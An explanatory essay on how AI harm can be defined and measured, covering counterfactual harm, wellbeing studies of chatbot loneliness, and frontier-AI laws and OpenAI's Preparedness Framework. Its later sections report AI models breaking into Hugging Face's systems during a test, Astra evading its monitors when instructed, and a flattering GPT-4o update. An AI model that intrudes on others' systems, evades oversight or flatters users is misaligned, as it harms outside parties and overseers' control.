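Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, even though the events are the same. They consider this flexibility an advantage. Richens and colleagues also change the default from case to case. They compare a doctor who neglects a patient with one who gives the standard treatment, but they compare a bystander who walks past with one who does nothing, which makes the harm zero.

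These choices fit common opinion because they already include a judgement about what people owe each other. This makes the reasoning circular if the formula is meant to determine what a developer owes its users. A regulator or professional body could avoid this circularity by setting a default for a whole class of products, such as the user having no access to the product.

Usual practice would be a poor default. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor followed them, then the doctor did no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues answer that the modeller can instead make giving no treatment the default. The same precaution matters for AI, because if the default were whatever other companies do, a company that copied its competitors would never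 count as harming anyone.

Someone also has to choose the utility function. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected, even if the system pursues another goal. Beckers and colleagues usually do too, but allow exceptions, such as using a parent's view of whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful. Companies often measure whether users click or renew. If a company used renewals as its utility function, a persona that kept lonely people subscribed by making them dependent on it would count as beneficial. To use wellbeing instead, the company would need a way to measure it. It would also need a rule for combining harms to different people, and Beckers and colleagues doubt that adding them up is always right.

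### What a trial can reveal

Even with the default and utility settled, a trial does not show how many people an action harms, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the narrowest range the data allow for the share of people harmed when each person's outcome is either good or bad. If the action does not lower the share of people who do well, the minimum is zero. The maximum is the share who do well without the action or the share who do badly with it, whichever is smaller.

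Without treatment, 50 per cent of patients survive, and with either treatment 20 per cent die, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. The figures of 0 and 0.1 depend on also knowing that treatment 1 never kills anyone and that the allergy is unrelated to robustness.

The company would face the same difficulty. Suppose 80 per cent of users are free of loneliness without a feature and 83 per cent with it. The feature might have harmed anywhere from none to 170,000 of the million users. Testing it on more people, however many, would not narrow this range.

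Dividing people into groups can narrow the range for how many were harmed. If 250,000 of a feature's one million users live alone, and the feature lowers the share of them who are free of loneliness by four percentage points, it must have harmed at least 10,000 people. Kallus applied this method to a trial of job counselling in France, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly improved the average outcome. But when he took their characteristics into account, he showed that the change must leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

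Extra assumptions can also help. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) assumes that people do better when a model's prediction about them is correct than when it is wrong. Researchers can check this against data from two models that they have tried in practice, by looking at cases where the models disagree and one is right. If people did better under the mistaken model, the assumption is false.

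A duty to rule out harm to more than 1 per cent of users would block almost every feature, including the harmless check-in. The bottom of the range is a more practical trigger, because if any group does worse on average, the company knows that it has harmed someone and can investigate. The rule would have to name the groups in advance, since the company will find harm only in the groups it checks.

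### The dispute over counterfactual harm in medicine

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, thinks that doctors should use estimates of counterfactual harm. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) invent a drug trial in which 49 per cent of patients survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, for men and women alike. They add a survey of patients who chose for themselves, in which 70 per cent of each sex took the drug. Among men, the survival rate was 70 per cent both for those who took it and for those who did not. Among women, it was 27 per cent for those who took it and 70 per cent for those who did not.

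Together, the trial and the survey show a difference between men and women that the trial alone could not. When men choose for themselves, 70 per cent survive, but only 21 per cent would survive if none of them took the drug. The drug must therefore save at least 49 per cent of men, and it cannot save more, because only 49 per cent survive when all of them take it. The trial found a net gain of 28 points for both sexes, so the drug must also kill 21 per cent of men, all of whom would have lived without it. A woman whom the drug would save must either have taken it and lived, or avoided it and died. Those two groups make up 28 per cent of women, so the drug can save at most that many. Since this equals the net gain, the drug kills no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation and that men face a serious decision.

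The argument assumes that patients respond to the drug the same way inside and outside a trial. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if a patient's expected outcome, given the relevant facts the doctor knows, is worse with it than without it. They argue that this definition is closer to how medical ethics deals with uncertainty. A doctor who meets the standard of due care has respected non-maleficence, even if some patients do worse than they would have untreated.

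This approach can also use the survey by treating a patient's inclination as one of the relevant facts. In Mueller and Pearl's figures, 70 per cent of the men inclined to take the drug survive with it and none without it. Of the men inclined to avoid it, 70 per cent survive without it and none with it. A doctor can therefore tell men to follow their inclination without calculating how many the drug would kill. Women do better with the drug whatever their inclination. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue more generally that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

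They can give different answers when a decision-maker gives harm extra weight. Suppose a doctor cannot learn what the men are inclined to do and uses a harm aversion of 2. The drug scores 0.49 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.07, and no drug scores 0.21. The doctor withholds the drug, and 28 more men in every 100 die. Someone who thinks that doing harm is much worse than allowing it might accept this, but it is a bad result for a formula meant to protect patients. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the counterfactual approach as "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause harm if doctors adopt it.

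Outsiders can check interventionist harm more easily, because a trial can measure everything the definition requires. But the companion persona would pass the test. The 10,000 users the persona makes lonelier would count only if the company could find something that distinguished them from the other users.

### More than two options

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a further problem with counting how many people a change harms. They imagine three ways to deal with latent tuberculosis:

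| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which is less severe, 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who changes treatment whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and end up prescribing weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics.

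A company that compares each update only with the previous version could go wrong in the same way. It could approve every update and still end up with a product that is worse for most users than the original. This happens because the rule counts people but ignores how much each one gains or loses. The harm-penalised score avoids this problem because an update can beat the current version only if average utility does not fall.

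Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which never produces a circular ranking. The order still depends on the numbers someone assigns to the outcomes. One reasonable-looking set of numbers puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

An assistant also makes a long series of choices, and each can affect the next. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to such sequences. At each step, its method estimates what share of people would be worse off under the action that is better on average, and how much they would lose.

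If a developer relies on an advanced system to do these calculations itself and avoid harmful actions, the developer needs to know how much harm the system expects to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for systems that choose actions using an internal model of the world. An observer who sees only such a system's behaviour and its results can at best place the expected harm within a range, even if the system's model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment.

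## Can wellbeing serve as the standard?

The company has to know what being worse off consists of before it can find that the lonely user is worse off than they would have been without the assistant. The usual answer is lower wellbeing, meaning that the person's life goes less well for them. Johansson and Risberg go further in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* by analysing harm itself as negative influence on wellbeing.

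De Villiers-Botha changes some familiar cases to support her claim that the counterfactual comparative account is not really neutral about wellbeing. In one, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, and most people doubt that this harms Robin. She then supposes that Robin has clinical depression, that his psychiatrist has recommended golf, and that he cannot afford clubs. Now it seems more plausible that Batman harms him. Robin would have been better off with the clubs in both versions, so that comparison alone does not explain the difference. She attributes it to people's earlier assumption that Robin was doing fine and that the clubs would hardly affect his wellbeing.

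She also changes the case of the choked philosopher. This time the philosopher trips over a book and permanently damages her windpipe, but the fall saves her from a runaway lawnmower that would have dismembered her. The account implies that the fall did not harm her overall. According to De Villiers-Botha, people still think it did, because a ruined windpipe is bad for someone on almost any view of wellbeing.

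A defender of the account can fairly reply that it measures harm by the size of the loss, and the depressed Robin loses more. The windpipe case is harder to explain away. Either way, a company can leave "worse off" undefined in a statement of principles, but a test requires someone to decide what to measure.

### Three theories and one contented user

Most theories of wellbeing belong to one of three families. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Preference theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

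Suppose a lonely user enjoys talking with an AI assistant, wants more of these conversations, and now sees friends once a month instead of once a week. A hedonist would add up how the user feels over the year, so an empty weekend could outweigh a pleasant hour on Friday night. On the simplest preference theory, the assistant is good for the user because they are getting what they want. But the user may also want to stay close to their friends, and many preference theorists count only the wants a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. An objective list theorist would count the lost friendships as bad even if the user never missed anyone, though other goods might outweigh that loss.

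All three families have well-known problems. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Preference theorists have to explain why satisfying an addict's cravings may not be good for the addict. Objective list theorists have to explain how something can be good for a person who is indifferent to it.

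A user who feels miserable, wants to stop and has lost touch with everybody is badly off under all the theories, so a duty can cover that person whichever theory is right. A contented user with fewer friends is a harder case, because whether that user is worse off depends on the theory.

### Indicators and the IEEE standard

Researchers usually measure wellbeing by asking people about it. They measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10, and mood by asking how happy or depressed they felt yesterday. Measures of functioning cover things like relationships and a sense of purpose. Some questionnaires combine several of these. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, includes a six-item scale on which "I feel lonely" counts against wellbeing.

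Mood is closest to what hedonists care about, and the number of friends someone sees belongs on an objective list. Life satisfaction is harder to match to a theory. It reflects a person's own standards, as preference theories do, but people can be satisfied because they have stopped hoping for what they wanted.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes technical standards, turned such indicators into a procedure called IEEE 7010. IEEE (2020) still lists it as active and offers it free. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who helped write it, describe five activities:

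1. The developer works out whom the system might affect and asks those people what effects they expect.
2. It chooses indicators from twelve domains, including mood, life satisfaction, health, community and work, and records why it chose each one.
3. It collects baseline data from users and from a statistically similar population, then measures again over time.
4. It analyses the results and uses them to improve the system.
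5. It repeats the process and improves the assessment itself.

The company with the assistant would therefore survey new users and similar non-users about their friendships and loneliness, then survey both groups again months later. This would be much more informative than a privacy audit but weaker than a randomised trial, because people who choose the assistant may already be getting lonelier. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is difficult to attribute changes to one product, but they think developers should improve the assessment instead of giving up on it.

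The larger gap is that IEEE 7010 leaves the developer to decide much of what happens after a bad result. The whole procedure is also voluntary. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which contains recommendations for adherents rather than the requirements of a full standard.

### What the trials found

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, along with time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

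Participants in the trial ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. All of them used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain either result. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more.

The comparison between topics is more informative. People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with open-ended ones (a regression coefficient of 0.03) but less emotionally dependent (−0.06). These figures adjust for time spent chatting, which the topics affected, so the comparison is not purely random. Even if it were, judging which group did better would require deciding how much loneliness matters compared with dependence.

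Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, included the control group that the earlier trial lacked. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed moods, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that the same people found the conversations pleasant. A company that measured only enjoyment would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured loneliness.

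The effects may still be small. According to the plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), 4,000 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people. The researchers also planned to ask how much money people would want to give up generative AI for a week. They expected that this amount might rise even if wellbeing did not, in which case people would value the tools more without being better off on the other measures.

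Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). With these p-values, the evidence for both effects is fairly modest. People on the longer break also spent more time socialising. Most participants had mainly used AI for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, so a company that studied only emotional conversations would miss this effect.

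This trial comes closest to the baseline of having no assistant, but participants gave up every company's assistant at once, so nobody could switch to a rival's product.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which the choice of comparison also matters. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive chatbot named Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam improved mood more than the journal did but had no more effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) questions the comparison with human partners because the students had met briefly in person beforehand and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

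Other studies have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, although it also fell in the control group. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that severely lonely students in China improved more over five months with the chatbot Replika than with standard psychological support. Perhaps the relief after a conversation soon fades for most people, while very isolated people benefit for longer.

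None of the four recent trials lasted more than four weeks, so they provide little evidence about a year of use. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four countries for twelve months. Loneliness predicted using chatbots for company, and such use predicted more loneliness later, but the study was not an experiment. The evidence is good enough that a developer should not assume daily personal conversations are good for people, but it does not establish that assistants make most users worse off.

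### Scoring a model's answers

Benchmarks are cheaper than trials because they don't require following users over time. The technology company Gloo released the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. It tests language models on 1,229 questions covering seven areas of life, including close relationships, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Other models grade most of the answers, and the overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. For example, scores of 90 in one area and 40 in another have a geometric mean of 60, compared with an ordinary average of 65. In the first tests, no model scored above 72 out of 100.

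HumaneBench, also from 2025, presents situations such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It tests each model with its usual instructions, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most of the models behaved harmfully when told to disregard wellbeing.

Both benchmarks measure replies, and good replies may not improve anyone's life. In the UBC trial, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and would probably have done well on a test of supportive conversation, yet it did not make students less lonely. Developers can use a benchmark to catch bad advice before release, but they would need a trial to find out whether users were losing touch with their friends.

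### When the assistant changes what people want

A year of conversations with an assistant can change the preferences by which a user judges it. Suppose that in January, a user rates an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening with the assistant at 5. By December, the user rates friends at 4 and the assistant at 7, and spends most evenings with the assistant. Each of those evenings leaves the user 3 points worse off by the January ratings, but 3 points better off by the December ratings. A company that surveys only its current users will collect only the December ratings.

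Relying on the January ratings would count good changes as losses too. Someone the assistant taught to love opera would also have preferences they lacked before. The company could consider how the change happened, because someone who learned more about an activity has better grounds for a new preference than someone the assistant flattered into it. It could also ask people again after a break like the one in Zhao and colleagues' trial. If most of them then wanted to use the assistant less, the company should trust their earlier answers less. Measuring mood and friendships as well would make the result depend less on which preferences count.

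### The people an average leaves out

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions. It concludes that the same system can intensify users' existing emotional states, helping some people and harming others. Fang and colleagues found a similar but small effect, in which personal conversations reduced contact with other people among participants who already had little. The results for the Chinese students, however, suggest that some isolated people benefit, so a company cannot assume it knows which users are most at risk. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare the effects by factors including age, relationship status and initial loneliness.

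Even a large trial can miss rare, severe harm. If the assistant caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000, about 100 people in a million would be affected. A trial of 6,000 users would have a 55 per cent chance of including no such crisis. The company therefore also needs a way to receive and investigate reports about individual users, whatever the average result.

### When the measure becomes the target

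Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A company that had to report high life satisfaction could survey users just after a cheerful conversation, or leave out those who had quit. Training a model on users' ratings creates a similar problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

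Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the wellbeing measures out of training and letting outsiders run the surveys. They can also use measures that are harder to improve through flattery. An assistant can easily cheer someone up briefly before a question about mood, but it would have more trouble changing how many dinners they ate alone that week.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Faith and spirituality was one of the areas where models scored lowest on the Flourishing AI Benchmark. An atheist might reasonably object to a developer that tried to raise that score, and someone who likes solitude might object to an assistant that kept encouraging them to see friends. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could deliberately become more distant as people use it more, and encourage them to connect with others. Some users would resent this, and it might not work. In their trial, heavy use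 was associated with a larger fall in socialising among people who used the neutral voice than among those who used text, even though the neutral voice was less emotionally engaging.

One reply is that developers already influence how people spend their time through reminders, personas and the tone of replies, so ignoring wellbeing would not make a product neutral. A developer can also change its own product without overruling anyone. For example, it can remove a companion persona that makes people lonelier, or publish the finding and let users set their own limits. The objection is much stronger against a developer that secretly steers people towards its own idea of a good life.

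### Monitoring wellbeing or achieving it

A duty to achieve wellbeing would be a bad rule for AI developers. Users' wellbeing depends on their jobs, health and families, so a developer could breach the duty because of a recession. The duty would also give the developer a reason to interfere in matters that are none of its business. And it would require beneficence, which goes beyond avoiding harm.

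A duty to monitor is more workable. The company could run a randomised trial before release and after major changes. The rule would have to specify how small an effect the trial must be able to detect, because that largely determines the trial's cost. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. By the French researchers' figures, 1,000 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. A small developer that adapts another company's model might not be able to afford even that, but if its changes were minor, it could perhaps rely on the original company's trial.

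Monitoring does not have to be very intrusive. Fréget and colleagues designed their trial around two questionnaires and did not collect any conversations. A company that plans to publish its model's weights could run a trial like this while it still controls the model.

But a company could fulfil a duty to monitor, discover that its assistant was making people lonelier, and carry on as before. The duty therefore has to cover how the company responds to a bad result. If people feel worse, are less satisfied with their lives and see less of their friends, as in the French trial, the three families of theories largely agree that they are worse off. The company should then have to fix or withdraw the feature responsible, or publicly justify keeping it. If users are contented but see less of their friends, it may be enough to require the company to tell them what it found and let them decide.

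## Which harms trigger a duty under present laws and company policies?

A rule that requires companies to respond to harm has to specify how serious the harm must be. For the most powerful AI models, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have tried to do this by naming particular injuries, such as deaths and property damage, rather than defining harm in general. The two American states also set numerical thresholds for these injuries. Companies' own policies are often triggered by what a model can do, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

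### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and identifies them by a training cutoff of 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that later fine-tuning counts towards this total. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

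These duties concern "catastrophic risk". According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition requires both the act and the scale of harm, although some summaries treat the acts alone as catastrophes.

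A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, review it every year and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before release and, according to CalMatters, send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

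One way a company can violate SB 53 is by failing to follow its own published framework. This makes the framework's commitments legally binding, but the law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can therefore limit its obligations under the framework by committing to less.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New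 York now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and help pay for the system, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A new office in that department can write further rules.

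### The European Union's definitions

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no numerical threshold for harm. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Widespread loneliness among an assistant's users could arguably count as an effect on public health.

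Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

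Harm to one person is enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They must write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must submit a first report by a deadline that ranges from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health.

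| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
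| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving a listed act | Same definition | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, send risk assessments to the state | Same, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, secure the model |
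| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million. A single violation in California would cost the same company at most $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue, which is probably less than the cost of delaying a major release by a day.

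### Capabilities as the trigger

Company policies need a trigger that works before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes "severe harm" as its starting point, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a much higher bar than California's. OpenAI then asks which abilities of a model could lead to harm on that scale. It tracks an ability only if the resulting risk passes five tests:

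1. There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. The harm would be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about in the same way with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
5. People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

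OpenAI checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running automated tests, with certain scores chosen in advance as warning signs. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper study by experts. If the group decides the model has reached a threshold, it assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

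A capability trigger avoids much of the argument about baselines because OpenAI does not have to work out what would otherwise have happened to a particular victim. In biology, it compares the help a model gives with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021. Fixing the year makes the comparison harder to manipulate, because the danger does not appear to shrink as other companies release similar models. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But capability is only a proxy for harm, since a model may never carry out an attack it is capable of, and a less capable model can still do damage.

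### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold became relevant in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

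On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened security and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, but paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI took these steps partly because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported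 that the company was still rewriting its safety framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, and it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the duty to halt began. The framework required a halt for models that had reached the Critical threshold, and extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecast would reach it. If only a formal finding counts, the duty to halt began on 1 September, after OpenAI had set out new security requirements. But the framework defines the threshold by what a model can do, and Astra may well have had that capability in early August, when some of its training and testing continued.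 A company that can keep working until it completes its assessment has a reason to delay the assessment. A better rule would start the duty once the company can no longer rule out the capability, and end it only if further tests rule the capability out.

Choosing the rating also took some judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. Experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to argue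 for a lower rating, and it deserves some credit for choosing the stricter one.

OpenAI reported other results that support that choice. One internal test used only serious browser flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra built working attacks on them much more often than its predecessor did, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor.

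When OpenAI released an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, it had a more settled procedure for models at this level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, divides the safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misbehaviour after release. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold as a reason to stop, but in practice it added safeguards and continued. That may be sensible if the safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, and there are other protections in case the model does not refuse. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to. The framework doesn't specify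 how much remaining risk is acceptable, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether these results were good enough.

Who applies the thresholds also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the thresholds. The models that did the damage were rated below Critical or not rated at all, since Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. Below Critical, the framework required security controls during development, but most other safeguards applied only to release or large-scale internal use. OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

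The American state laws might not have required a report of such a break-in either. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what counts as a critical safety incident, including a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls. A model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not qualify. Older laws have no such threshold. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer fraud law.

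### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not on that list, although Brookings counts it among the companies covered by SB 53.

The companies agreed to adopt internal controls over their models, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The controls are supposed to monitor what the models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line suggesting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally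 binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House published a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

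These steps are useful, and an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the duties begin on set dates, and no particular harm or capability triggers them. The auditors have no deadline, and the accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores a bad audit. Some of the government's standards are also hard to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published a voluntary testing framework it completed in August.

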